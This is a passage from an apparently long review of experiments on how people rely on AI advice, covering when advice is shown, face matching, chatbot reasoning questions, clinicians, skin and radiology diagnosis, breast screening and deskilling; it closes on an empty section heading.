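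This calculation assumes that people who get no advice on a case decide as they would if there were no AI. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) questioned that assumption and used wildlife photographs that might contain an animal to test different ways of telling people that the AI had deferred to them. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption on clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They summarise the wildlife study as showing that deferral can reduce the harm from inaccurate AI.

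In their own experiment, 259 clinicians decided how to treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination or none. The AI scored each condition separately, and one group of clinicians saw every score. For the other group, the researchers replaced the wrong scores, and a few right ones, with a message that the model "defers to you". The table covers only decisions where the researchers had marked the AI's score for withholding, and about 89% of those scores were wrong.

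| | No AI | Advice shown | Advice withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the advice brought unneeded treatments back to their usual level, but clinicians still missed as many needed treatments as when they saw the bad advice. The fall in accuracy from 62% to 55% was not statistically significant, while the rise in missed treatments was. Every clinician did the unaided cases first, so tiredness could have contributed to that rise.

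Jabbour and colleagues suggest that when the AI showed no score for a condition, clinicians may have taken this to mean that the patient didn't have it, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. Or the conditions with visible scores may have come to mind more easily. In an exploratory analysis, missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in their practice, and by 2 points among those who had.

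The researchers used the correct answers to decide which advice to withhold, so the system withheld every error. A real AI would have to rely on its own uncertainty, so it would withhold more good advice than this system did and still show the mistakes it was confident about.

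## Answering before or after seeing the advice

People ignore most AI advice in some experiments and accept nearly all of it in others. In the pooled data of *Beyond AI advice*, when people disagreed with the AI, they accepted only 34% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) found that people who consulted a chatbot followed about 80% of its wrong answers.

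One likely reason is that people in most of the pooled datasets answered before seeing the advice, while Shaw and Nave's participants could open the chat without answering first. Someone who sees the advice first tends to start from it and needs a reason to reject it, which psychologists call anchoring, whereas someone who has already answered needs a reason to abandon that answer.

### Changing the order

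In a 2021 experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, online workers predicted whether each of 40 offenders would be rearrested within three years of release. For the first 14, they learned what had happened. For the other 26, they saw a prediction from a statistical tool trained on sentencing records from Pennsylvania. One group saw the tool's prediction together with the offender's profile, while the other made their own prediction first and could revise it after seeing the tool's.

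Fogliato and colleagues concluded that the two orders gave similar results. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* questions this, because an ideally rational decision-maker would have scored differently in the two groups, so similar scores don't show that people used the tool equally well. To use invented figures, someone who scores 65% has used the information better if the highest possible score was 67% than if it was 75%.

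Other evidence favours answering first. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) cite an earlier experiment in which people made better decisions when they decided for themselves before seeing the AI's recommendation. They then tested this order alongside two other ways of making people think before they see advice.

The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. For each one, they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its advice and explanation immediately, and one of the two immediate designs also showed a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the advice, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table combines the two immediate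 designs into one group and the three designs that made people think first into another.

| | No AI | Advice at once | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Would like to use the system often (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
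| Trusted the AI (1 to 5) | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Found the system complex (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Thinking first reduced overreliance, but people still followed almost half of the wrong advice and did much worse on those meals than people without AI. Overall accuracy barely changed, which implies that thinking first also made people reject some correct advice. By the accuracy identity, people who thought first picked the right ingredient on about 67% of the meals that the AI got right, compared with 72% for people who saw the advice immediately. If people kept responding to right and wrong advice at the same rates, showing the advice immediately would lead to higher accuracy once the AI was right on more than about 80% of meals.

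Buçinca and colleagues emphasise that people gave worse ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. On average, the ratings were only modestly worse. People found the designs that made them think first significantly more complex, but the differences in trust and in wanting to use the system were not significant. The added time could be a larger drawback, since the 30-second wait was nearly as long as the roughly 35 seconds participants spent per meal on average, including questionnaires.

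The benefit also depended on the person. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy mental effort found the best complete replacement 11% of the time if they had to think first and 2% if they saw the advice at once. For other people, the figures were 6% and 3%, not a significant difference. But thinking first made both groups much better at picking the right ingredient to remove.

The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that answering first is better than clicking or waiting.

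### Showing advice only when someone asks or disagrees

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested similar designs with a more accurate AI. Participants judged whether two photographs showed the same man, with advice from a face recognition network that was right on 92.5% of the pairs. In the first experiment, 80 people saw the advice alongside half the pairs and had to press a key to see it for the other half.

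People requested advice on only 26.5% of the pairs when they had to ask for it. Overall accuracy was about the same whether advice was automatic or on request. People did slightly better with automatic advice when the AI was right and worse with it when the AI was wrong, though the latter difference was not significant.

People followed advice more when they had asked for it than when it appeared automatically, probably because they asked when they were undecided. In a second experiment, participants always saw the AI's answer, but for some pairs of faces they had to press a key to see its similarity score. When they asked for the score, they agreed with the AI less than usual, probably because they already doubted its answer.

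In a third experiment, 86 people judged some pairs with the AI's advice shown alongside. For other pairs, they answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs. They could then change their answer. The table gives the outcomes per 100 decisions.

| | Advice alongside | Advice only after a conflicting answer |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 92.3 | 93.2 |
| Person wrong, AI right | 5.6 | 4.0 |
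| Person wrong, AI wrong | 2.1 | 2.8 |

The difference in overall accuracy was not significant. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed advice reduces overreliance but increases underreliance. The full counts from this experiment show the reverse. When people answered before seeing the advice, they ended up rejecting fewer of the AI's right answers and giving the same wrong answer as the AI more often.

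Kokje and colleagues report a lower figure for overreliance (0.9 per 100) because they count only cases where people saw the advice. In another 1.9 per 100, the person's first answer matched the AI's wrong one, so no advice appeared to prompt a second look. An alert that appears only after a disagreement can't help people notice mistakes they share with the AI. The last row of the table is uncertain because the AI was wrong on only nine of the 120 pairs.

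When advice appeared, people switched to it 59% of the time if it was right and 16% if it was wrong. Answering first therefore doesn't always make people as reluctant to switch as the pooled 34% suggests.

### Asking a chatbot for reasoning answers

Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with seven reasoning questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The tempting answer for the price of the ball is ten cents, but the correct answer is five. Participants could consult GPT-4o in a chat window next to each question. The researchers had secretly instructed it to argue for the correct answer on some questions, chosen at random, and for the tempting one on the others.

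In the first experiment, with 359 people, those who had the chat window opened it on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of the AI's right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", adopting the AI's answer with hardly any checking.

Shaw and Nave's rates differ from the pooled rates partly because the pooled rates cover only cases in which the person and the AI disagreed. Shaw and Nave also counted questions on which the person would have given the chatbot's answer anyway.

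Without AI, people got 46% of the questions right. If they had answered first and then responded to advice at the pooled rates, they would have agreed with about 64% of the chatbot's right answers and at most 63% of its wrong ones. The 63% assumes that every mistake they made alone matched the chatbot's. The observed rates are well above both figures, so how agreement is counted doesn't explain the whole difference.

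The order may explain some of the remaining difference, but people also chose when to open the chat. They probably opened it on questions they found hard, where they had no firm answer to defend. The experiments that assigned the order at random found smaller differences.

The next table gives accuracy in two of the experiments. It covers all questions, including those on which people left the chat closed.

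| | No AI | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each question whether they had been right. When these participants consulted the chatbot, they rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for people without pay or feedback. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious of the chatbot.

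People still scored lower when the chatbot was wrong than when they had no AI, by 19 points with pay and feedback and by 12 points without them. Shaw and Nave changed pay and feedback together, so the experiment can't show which of them helped.

In the second experiment, a 30-second limit lowered accuracy without AI from 46.9% to 32.6%, but it did not measurably change how much accuracy depended on the chatbot being right. Among people who used the chatbot on at least two questions, those with no limit scored 80.0% when it was right and 20.4% when it was wrong, while those with the limit scored 71.3% and 12.1%. The gap was about 60 points in both groups.

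### Losing the option to say "I don't know"

In real life, people can often decline to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether AI advice makes them less willing to do so. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as which animal is on the bow of the pirate ship in *Asterix and Obelix*. They could always leave the answer blank or write that they didn't know.

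Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that Step 3.5 Flash, an LLM from StepFun, almost always got wrong. In the first experiment, participants could query the model live. In the others, they saw one of three answers that the researchers had saved for each question. In the paid groups, participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for "I don't know".

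| Experiment | AI advice | Paid for accuracy | "I don't know": no AI | "I don't know": with AI | Right: no AI | Right: with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | On request | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | On request | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | On request | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | On request | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | On request | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | On request | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
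| 4 | Displayed automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Displayed automatically | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Across the unpaid groups in experiments 2 to 4, 27.5% of answers were right without AI and 9.2% were right with it. With AI, then, many people gave wrong answers to questions they would otherwise have got right, as well as to questions they would otherwise have answered with "I don't know". In the unpaid groups of experiment 4, the share of wrong answers rose from 38% without AI to 92% with it.

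The unpaid participants who were automatically shown the saved answers scored 7%. Copying every answer word for word would have scored about 6%, because one of the 18 saved answers (that the turtle in *Momo* is green) was on the researchers' list of acceptable answers.

Results were similar whether people requested the advice or saw it automatically. This is weak evidence about whether having a choice matters, because people usually chose to see the advice. In experiment 3, unpaid participants requested it on an average of 5.3 of the six questions, and paid participants on 4.5. The researchers also tested requested and automatic advice in separate experiments, so they did not randomly assign people to one or the other.

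Paying people for accuracy made them request less advice, and raised the share of right answers by about six or seven percentage points among those with AI. Without AI, pay improved accuracy only in experiment 2. In some groups, pay also made people say "I don't know" more often, as Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted. They had also expected AI to weaken this effect, but it did not do so significantly in any experiment.

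The incentive was small. Based on the averages for experiment 3, paid participants with AI would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions and those without AI about 3 cents, while answering "I don't know" to every question would have cost them nothing. The researchers did not record whether participants looked for answers elsewhere, so pay may have led some to search online instead of relying on memory.

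### What a nearly always wrong adviser can show

If an AI is usually right, people may say "I don't know" less often simply because they have learned something from it. Marcoccia and colleagues ruled out that explanation by using wrong advice. Their result shows that people will give up both their doubts and their right answers for a plausible reply, even when they could decline to answer without penalty.

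The researchers also argue that the fall can't reflect sensible delegation to a reliable tool. The tool they used was unreliable, but participants didn't know that. They received no feedback, and a question about a pirate ship gave them little to check an answer against. Someone who expects a chatbot to be right most of the time has reason to accept its answer. That expectation was wrong for this model but might have been right for another. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all three missed the hardest question, about a character's car, but they were often right on the others.

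The design also can't measure agreement with correct advice, because almost none of the advice was correct, so it can't show whether people tell good advice from bad or whether having an AI helps them overall. Shaw and Nave used both kinds of advice, and their results look more favorable. In their first experiment, correct advice raised accuracy by 25 points and wrong advice lowered it by 14. With equal amounts of each, people would gain about five points on average, despite following most of the wrong advice.

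Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers disappear to the same extent when the AI is usually right. If people learned over time how reliable the AI was, they might give that answer more often with an unreliable AI and less often with a reliable one.

### Why advice can raise or lower confidence

In experiment 2, Marcoccia and colleagues also asked people how confident they were, from 0 to 100. Without pay, average confidence was 30 for people without AI and 76 for people with it. With pay, the averages were 38 and 74. Shaw and Nave found a smaller rise in their first experiment, from 65 to 77, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

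Advice made people less confident in an experiment by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld of Ivey Business School, published in *Decision Support Systems* in August 2026 and described in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026). After a short conversation, 440 participants decided how much money to give another player and predicted how much that player had given them. They rated their confidence, saw an estimate labelled as an AI's, and made a final prediction. The researchers had set the estimate above or below each person's first prediction.

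Confidence fell after people saw the advice, and it fell further among those who rejected the advice and kept their own answer. Some of the fall might have come from considering the same question a second time, which can't be checked because every participant received advice.

These findings are compatible because they concern confidence in different things. Most people in the film experiments had little idea of the answer until the AI gave them one, so their high ratings mainly reflect confidence in the AI's answer. In the money experiment, everyone stated a prediction before seeing the advice, which always contradicted it, so their ratings show how confident they remained in their own answer.

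The third face-matching experiment fits this account. When the AI contradicted their first answer, people who correctly kept it were more confident than people who correctly switched. Those who correctly switched were no more confident than people who ended up wrong. People may feel less sure of an answer they take from an AI when they have just given a different one.

Confidence also affects who takes advice. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) cites earlier work showing that people request less advice when they are confident in their ability. As with the RAVEN puzzles, initial confidence was linked to reliance in the money experiment, though mainly among people whose confidence matched their accuracy. In that group, 48% of those with low confidence moved towards the advice, compared with 14% of those with high confidence. Confident people may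 therefore be more likely to reject advice when they answer first, and less likely to see it when they have to ask for it.

The order is only a probable explanation for the opposite effects on confidence, because the experiments also differed in their tasks, the form of the advice, and whether they compared separate groups or the same people before and after. Kokje and colleagues did not measure confidence when the advice appeared alongside the faces, so their data can't show whether order was the cause. A direct test would use the same questions and advice, assign the order at random, and include a group that answers twice without advice.

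## Novices, experts and clinicians

Novices make more mistakes than experts, so good advice can correct more of them, but novices also have less knowledge to help them notice when advice is wrong. Experts are better able to notice bad advice, but they may also dismiss good advice.

Novices would gain more from AI advice than experts even if both groups judged it equally well. Suppose a novice and an expert do a two-option task with an AI that is right 80% of the time. When they disagree with the AI, both accept 34% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, the pooled rates in *Beyond AI advice*. A novice who is right 55% of the time alone would rise to 65%. An expert who is right 90% of the time alone would fall to 89%, because the AI is wrong in more than two-thirds of their disagreements. If the expert accepted only 5% of the wrong answers, their accuracy would rise to about 92%.

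### Lay people and doctors judging skin photographs

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, tested both groups, but on different tasks. In the first experiment, 623 people with no medical background each judged whether 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. An image network's advice was right for ten of the 12. Some people saw only its prediction and confidence. Others also saw a heatmap, similar images, or an explanation by GPT-4V, an image-reading LLM that OpenAI released in 2023.

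Average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with the AI. The table gives the change in percentage points for each kind of support.

| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With a heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With an LLM explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

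LLM explanations made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Compared with showing only the AI's prediction, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. At those rates, explanations would improve overall accuracy with any AI that is right more than about 58% of the time. People would have scored 83.3% by copying every AI answer, so on accuracy alone they followed the AI too little.

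Accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, but missing a melanoma is far more dangerous than having a harmless mole checked. Most of the improvement came on harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11.1 points. Half of the photographs showed melanomas, so the overall gain of 6.1 points implies that people became only about one point better at recognising them.

Lay people also had trouble judging the quality of an explanation. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and usefulness, and the advantage of LLM text over heatmaps and similar images was more noticeable when these ratings were low. In one case, the network misclassified an unusual mole as a melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation supported the mistake by citing a real warning sign of melanoma, that one half of the mole did not match the other. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt may have made the explanations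 sound more confident.

In the second experiment, 153 primary care doctors had the much harder task of typing up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, and the right one was among their three only 16.1% of the time. With an AI that was right on about 79% of cases, these figures rose by 21.5 and 43.5 percentage points. The doctors gained most from the prediction alone and least from the LLM explanation, but the difference was not statistically significant.

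Wrong advice had almost no effect on the doctors' accuracy. They were rarely right without AI, so they had few right answers to lose, and replacing one wrong diagnosis with another would not have changed their score. If they would also have scored 11.5% on the photographs that the AI got wrong, following its advice every time would have lowered that score by only 11.5 points. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, MIT's report on the study, takes the result to mean that clinicians caught the AI's errors, but the effect could have been small even if they had missed them.

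The doctors also missed a large potential gain. With AI, their first diagnosis was right about a third of the time, far less often than the AI's. They often put the right diagnosis second or third, which suggests they treated the AI's answer as a possibility to consider.

Xu and colleagues provide better evidence for an effect of expertise because they gave doctors and 320 medical students the same task. The students relied on the AI more than the doctors did. But part of the comparison uses a questionable measure, which counts participants as "deferential" if they got every case wrong that the AI got wrong. Most participants saw only about two such cases. A doctor who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would miss both in 78% of attempts, and so would usually count as deferential. The measure therefore doesn't distinguish following the AI from not knowing the answer. This may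 also partly explain why "deferential" lay people were less accurate before they saw any advice (65.8% against 72.5%).

### A panel of dermatologists as the adviser

*An AI-powered dermatology program led to more confident, accurate diagnoses* (Lutton, 2026) describes a study in *JAMA Dermatology* that compared AI advice with a real expert consensus. The researchers randomly assigned people to identify skin conditions with web searches, AI predictions, or an interface showing a dermatologist panel's answers. People were right 7.9% of the time with web searches, 22.8% with the AI and 36.2% with the panel.

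This suggests that lay people can benefit more from a better adviser even when they can't check the advice. All three groups still gave mostly wrong answers, and the AI did not improve people's understanding of what to do next.

### Radiologists and persuasive reasons

A South Korean study tested whether expertise protects radiologists from an LLM's well-argued mistakes. Researchers at Seoul National University Hospital had ten readers diagnose 100 chest imaging cases, first alone and then with an LLM. RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap* reports that the researchers randomly assigned each reader to one of two set-ups. In one, GPT-5 was given patient details and a radiologist's written description of the images, and diagnosed 76% of cases correctly. In the other, GPT-4o was given the images themselves and diagnosed 27% correctly.

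According to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, readers with more expertise had 0.54 times the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion. This is a ratio of odds, not probabilities, so if less expert readers accepted 60% of wrong suggestions, more expert readers would accept about 45%. That is a substantial reduction, but the experts would still accept many wrong suggestions.

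A better-written rationale made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions (odds ratio 0.79) and more likely to accept wrong ones (1.71). In one case, the LLM mistook a rare solitary fibrous tumour for a synovial sarcoma but gave persuasive reasons, and four of five readers accepted the diagnosis. In another, three of five readers first misdiagnosed a fungal infection, but all five got it right after reading the LLM's answer.

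AuntMinnie credits the radiologists' descriptions with raising the model's accuracy from 27% to 76%. But the two set-ups also used different models, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the descriptions. The cases came from a teaching collection and were probably harder than routine work. Ten readers are also too few to represent radiologists in general.

Expertise does not always reduce the effect of advice. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* describes a randomized experiment in which step-by-step explanations from GPT-4 helped general and subspecialized radiologists about equally. Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) reports that radiologists and other physicians may rely too much on an AI that points to a specific area of an X-ray.

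### Experts get better answers from an LLM

In the skin experiments, the network's advice was based on the photograph, so it did not depend on who was asking. An LLM's advice often depends on information from the user, and experts may provide better information than novices.

*The Expertise Paradox*, by Severin Schramm of the Technical University of Munich and colleagues, tested AI diagnostic suggestions on 40 complex brain MRI cases. Four neuroradiologists, four radiology residents and four neurology or neurosurgery residents each described the main finding and listed three diagnoses. GPT-4.1 then suggested three diagnoses based on the case and that reader's description, and the reader could revise the list.

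RT Medical reports how much more often the right diagnosis appeared among the reader's three after the LLM's suggestions:

| Readers | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Neurology and neurosurgery residents | 19.4 |
| Radiology residents | 14.7 |
| Neuroradiologists | 4.4 (not significant) |

AuntMinnie's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers, but experts not so much* reports that the LLM was more accurate when it worked from descriptions by more experienced readers. The neuroradiologists therefore got the best advice, but they gained the least from it. The less experienced readers gained more, but *LLM support in brain MRI shows an expertise paradox* notes that they still performed worse than the neuroradiologists. A novice who describes a case badly can therefore be at a disadvantage before the LLM gives any advice.

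Novices can still do better with an LLM than with a search engine. In *Human AI collaboration in large language model assisted brain MRI*, six radiology residents with about half a year's experience of brain MRI were right on 61.4% of cases with an LLM-based search tool and 46.5% with ordinary internet search.

### What 330 clinicians did with advice

*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) combines four studies with 330 clinicians and over 15,000 decisions. The combined figures mostly reflect endoscopy, which supplied 274 of the clinicians and about 12,000 of the decisions. The other studies covered MRI scans, heart traces (ECGs) and spinal X-rays. In all four, clinicians answered before they saw the advice.

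The ECG study gives the clearest contrast between novices and experts. Its 21 participants read 20 traces with a simulated AI that was right on 70% of them. Novices changed their answers in 25% of cases, and experts in 6%. The balance of helpful and harmful changes implies that accuracy rose by about 18 percentage points for novices and about three for experts.

Participants then read explanations that a cardiologist had prepared, 40% of which were deliberately wrong or not fully relevant. Few people changed their answers again. The paper recommends giving novices advice without explanations, partly because the explanations had less influence. But participants had already responded to the advice, which left fewer mistakes for the explanations to correct. The comparison doesn't show that novices would do worse if they saw both at once.

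The MRI results match the earlier knee counts, so they are not new evidence that radiologists underuse advice. *Under what influence* estimates that the AI would prevent one error in every 19 scans. The earlier counts show a much smaller benefit of 15 more correct answers in 1,548 readings, or about one in 103.

In the much larger endoscopy study, specialists and trainees both improved with AI and relied on it appropriately about equally often, so the study does not show the same contrast between experts and novices. But participants saw the AI's markings only when they watched each video a second time, so some would probably have corrected their answers without AI. The X-ray study suggests that residents gained more than specialists, but it had only seven doctors and 12 images.

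### Doctors diagnosing written cases

Text-based trials often let doctors decide what to ask, so the results depend on how well doctors question the LLM and how they judge its answers. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors one hour to work through up to six written cases. All of the doctors could use their usual medical references, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders scored the diagnoses the doctors considered, the evidence they gave for and against each one, and the next steps they proposed.

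The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was two points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so the trial found no clear benefit. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, but this estimate is uncertain (interval 2 to 30 points) because it is based on only a few cases.

The result can't be read as a rate of underreliance, because the doctors may have rejected good advice or never received it. When the researchers tested GPT-4 alone, they gave it the full case and a carefully written prompt, whereas the doctors used it however they liked.

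A second trial by Goh and colleagues, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), was more favourable to the LLM. In it, 92 doctors decided how to manage patients in five written cases. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those with conventional resources and spent about two minutes longer on each case. Doctors with GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4 alone. Managing a patient involves weighing several reasonable options, so an LLM can help by listing things the doctor has overlooked, even if the doctor disagrees with its overall plan.

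Everett and colleagues built a more structured system for their 2025 trial, *From Tool to Teammate*. The LLM made its own assessment, then compared it with the doctor's and pointed out where they agreed and differed. The 70 participating clinicians scored about 85% when the LLM gave its assessment first, 82% when they gave theirs first, and 75% with conventional resources. These gains suggest that the first trial's disappointing result was partly due to how doctors used the chatbot.

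Unlike these three trials, Qazi and colleagues' 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, deliberately gave some doctors wrong advice. All 44 doctors had completed training in using AI and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o on six written cases. The researchers inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases, for one group only.

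Doctors scored 73.3% when some of the advice contained errors and 84.9% when none did, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the errors didn't affect scores on the three unaltered cases, they lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points. Every participant had been trained in AI, which did not prevent the drop, but the trial can't show whether the training helped. The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice was worse than none.

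The models in these trials are now old. A more accurate model would make fewer mistakes, but doctors would still have to notice the ones that remained.

### Experienced tutors who were not better at the task

Years of experience do not guarantee greater skill at the specific task an experiment tests. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 online workers to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. Praise counted as effective if it was specific and recognised the student's effort. All participants first studied guidelines and examples. GPT-4 advised them in four of the five rounds and judged 80% of the responses correctly.

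The table compares the round without AI to the round that showed only GPT-4's verdict. The last two rows split each person's mistakes in both rounds by whether GPT-4's verdict was right, even though nobody saw it in the round without AI.

| | Tutors: no AI | Tutors: with AI | Online workers: no AI | Online workers: with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right overall | 69.6% | 70.3% | 71.4% | 74.2% |
| Wrong where GPT-4 was right | 25.1% | 20.6% | 22.3% | 13.4% |
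| Wrong where GPT-4 was wrong | 51.6% | 66.0% | 53.6% | 75.5% |

When shown GPT-4's verdict, the tutors followed it less often than the online workers did, whether it was right or wrong. Because GPT-4 was usually right, the online workers gained more overall.

Chen and colleagues describe this as experts underusing good advice, but the tutors were no more accurate than the online workers without AI, so they had no extra skill that would justify overruling the AI. Their reluctance may have come from confidence in their experience. The two groups also differed in other ways, including average age (22 for the tutors, 39 for the online workers). The test of whether AI improved one group's accuracy more than the other's was not significant, so the evidence for different gains is weak.

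Experience therefore helps only if it improves a person's judgement of the case or the advice, and not just their confidence.

### AI in breast cancer screening

Screening programmes can use AI to change who reads each image as well as what the reader sees. Gommers and colleagues (*The Lancet*, January 2026) reported a Swedish randomized trial of about 106,000 women. Screening with AI support found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% when two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. The AI did not increase false alarms.

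The AI first gave each mammogram a risk score. Most mammograms then went to one radiologist, and those with the highest scores went to two. The radiologists could also see the AI's risk scores and its marks on suspicious areas. This process cut their reading workload by 44% in the trial's interim results.

The trial compares two complete ways of running a screening programme, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from sorting, from concentrating second readings on the riskiest images, or from radiologists following the AI's marks. To measure the effect of advice alone, an experiment would have to keep the number of readers and the selection of cases the same in both groups.

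The percentages are the cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus interval cancers, which are diagnosed before the next screening. AI-supported screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening. The difference in interval cancers was much smaller, about 1.55 per 1,000 with AI support and 1.76 without, a 12% reduction that was not statistically significant. Some of the additional cancers may therefore have been slow-growing ones that the next screening would have found, or ones that would never have caused harm, while others may have been dangerous cancers found early. The trial's results do not yet show whether AI support prevents deaths.

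### An LLM in Kenyan clinics

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) reports a study of an LLM in daily use, covering 39,849 patient visits at 15 primary care clinics in Nairobi. Penda Health, which runs the clinics, carried out the study with OpenAI. Some clinicians had AI Consult, a tool based on GPT-4o that checked their notes during a visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Red meant a potentially serious problem that the clinician had to look at before continuing, though the clinician still made the decision.

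Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. AI Consult responded to what the clinician had already written, like the face-matching system that gave advice only after a conflicting answer. Clinicians didn't have to think of a question or read advice on every case. This may be why it worked better than giving doctors a chatbot, but no group in the study had a chatbot for comparison.

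The reviewers judged care from written records, so some of the improvement could reflect better notes. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the two groups. The study shows that an LLM can reduce apparent errors in real clinics, but it doesn't establish that patients became healthier.

### Losing or gaining skill

Even when AI improves today's decisions, people may lose skills if they stop practising them. The best-known evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025), which studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four colonoscopy centres in Poland. It measured how often they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

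| Colonoscopies | Number | Share with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the centres introduced AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

When endoscopists worked without AI, the detection rate was six percentage points lower after their centres introduced AI than before. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that endoscopists who got used to the AI's prompts became less attentive or less motivated when they worked without them.

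But the endoscopists may also have been busier or more tired, since the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 after, and the patients may have been different. Detection was lower than before even when the AI was on, which suggests that loss of skill wasn't the only cause, unless the AI made up for only part of it. The study had no similar centres that never introduced AI, so it can't separate these explanations. It also can't show whether endoscopists would regain any lost skill after some practice without AI.

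Novices can learn from working with AI. *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two field experiments in which medical novices looked for lung cancer on CT scans. The AI gave a probability of cancer and usually described six features of the scan. In the first experiment, novices were right 68% of the time with no AI, 71% with AI only in training, 75% with AI only while diagnosing, and 81% with AI for both.

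Training with the AI made novices less likely to reject its correct advice. They did so 16% of the time, compared with 23% for novices who first had it while diagnosing. They still rejected its wrong advice about two-thirds of the time. The share of cancers caught was nine percentage points lower among novices who had the AI only while diagnosing than among those who never had it, but the former were more accurate overall because they raised fewer false alarms.

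In the second experiment, one group of novices had AI help for the first 15 of 30 cases and then worked alone. On the last 15, they were about ten points more accurate than novices who had never had the AI. This is the opposite of the pattern in Poland, but the experiment was much shorter and its participants still had a lot to learn. He, Li and colleagues suggest that the novices learned because they had to incorporate the AI's probabilities and features into their own diagnosis. Endoscopists who already know what adenomas look like have less to learn from an AI that draws boxes around them.

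## Combining separate human and AI judgements

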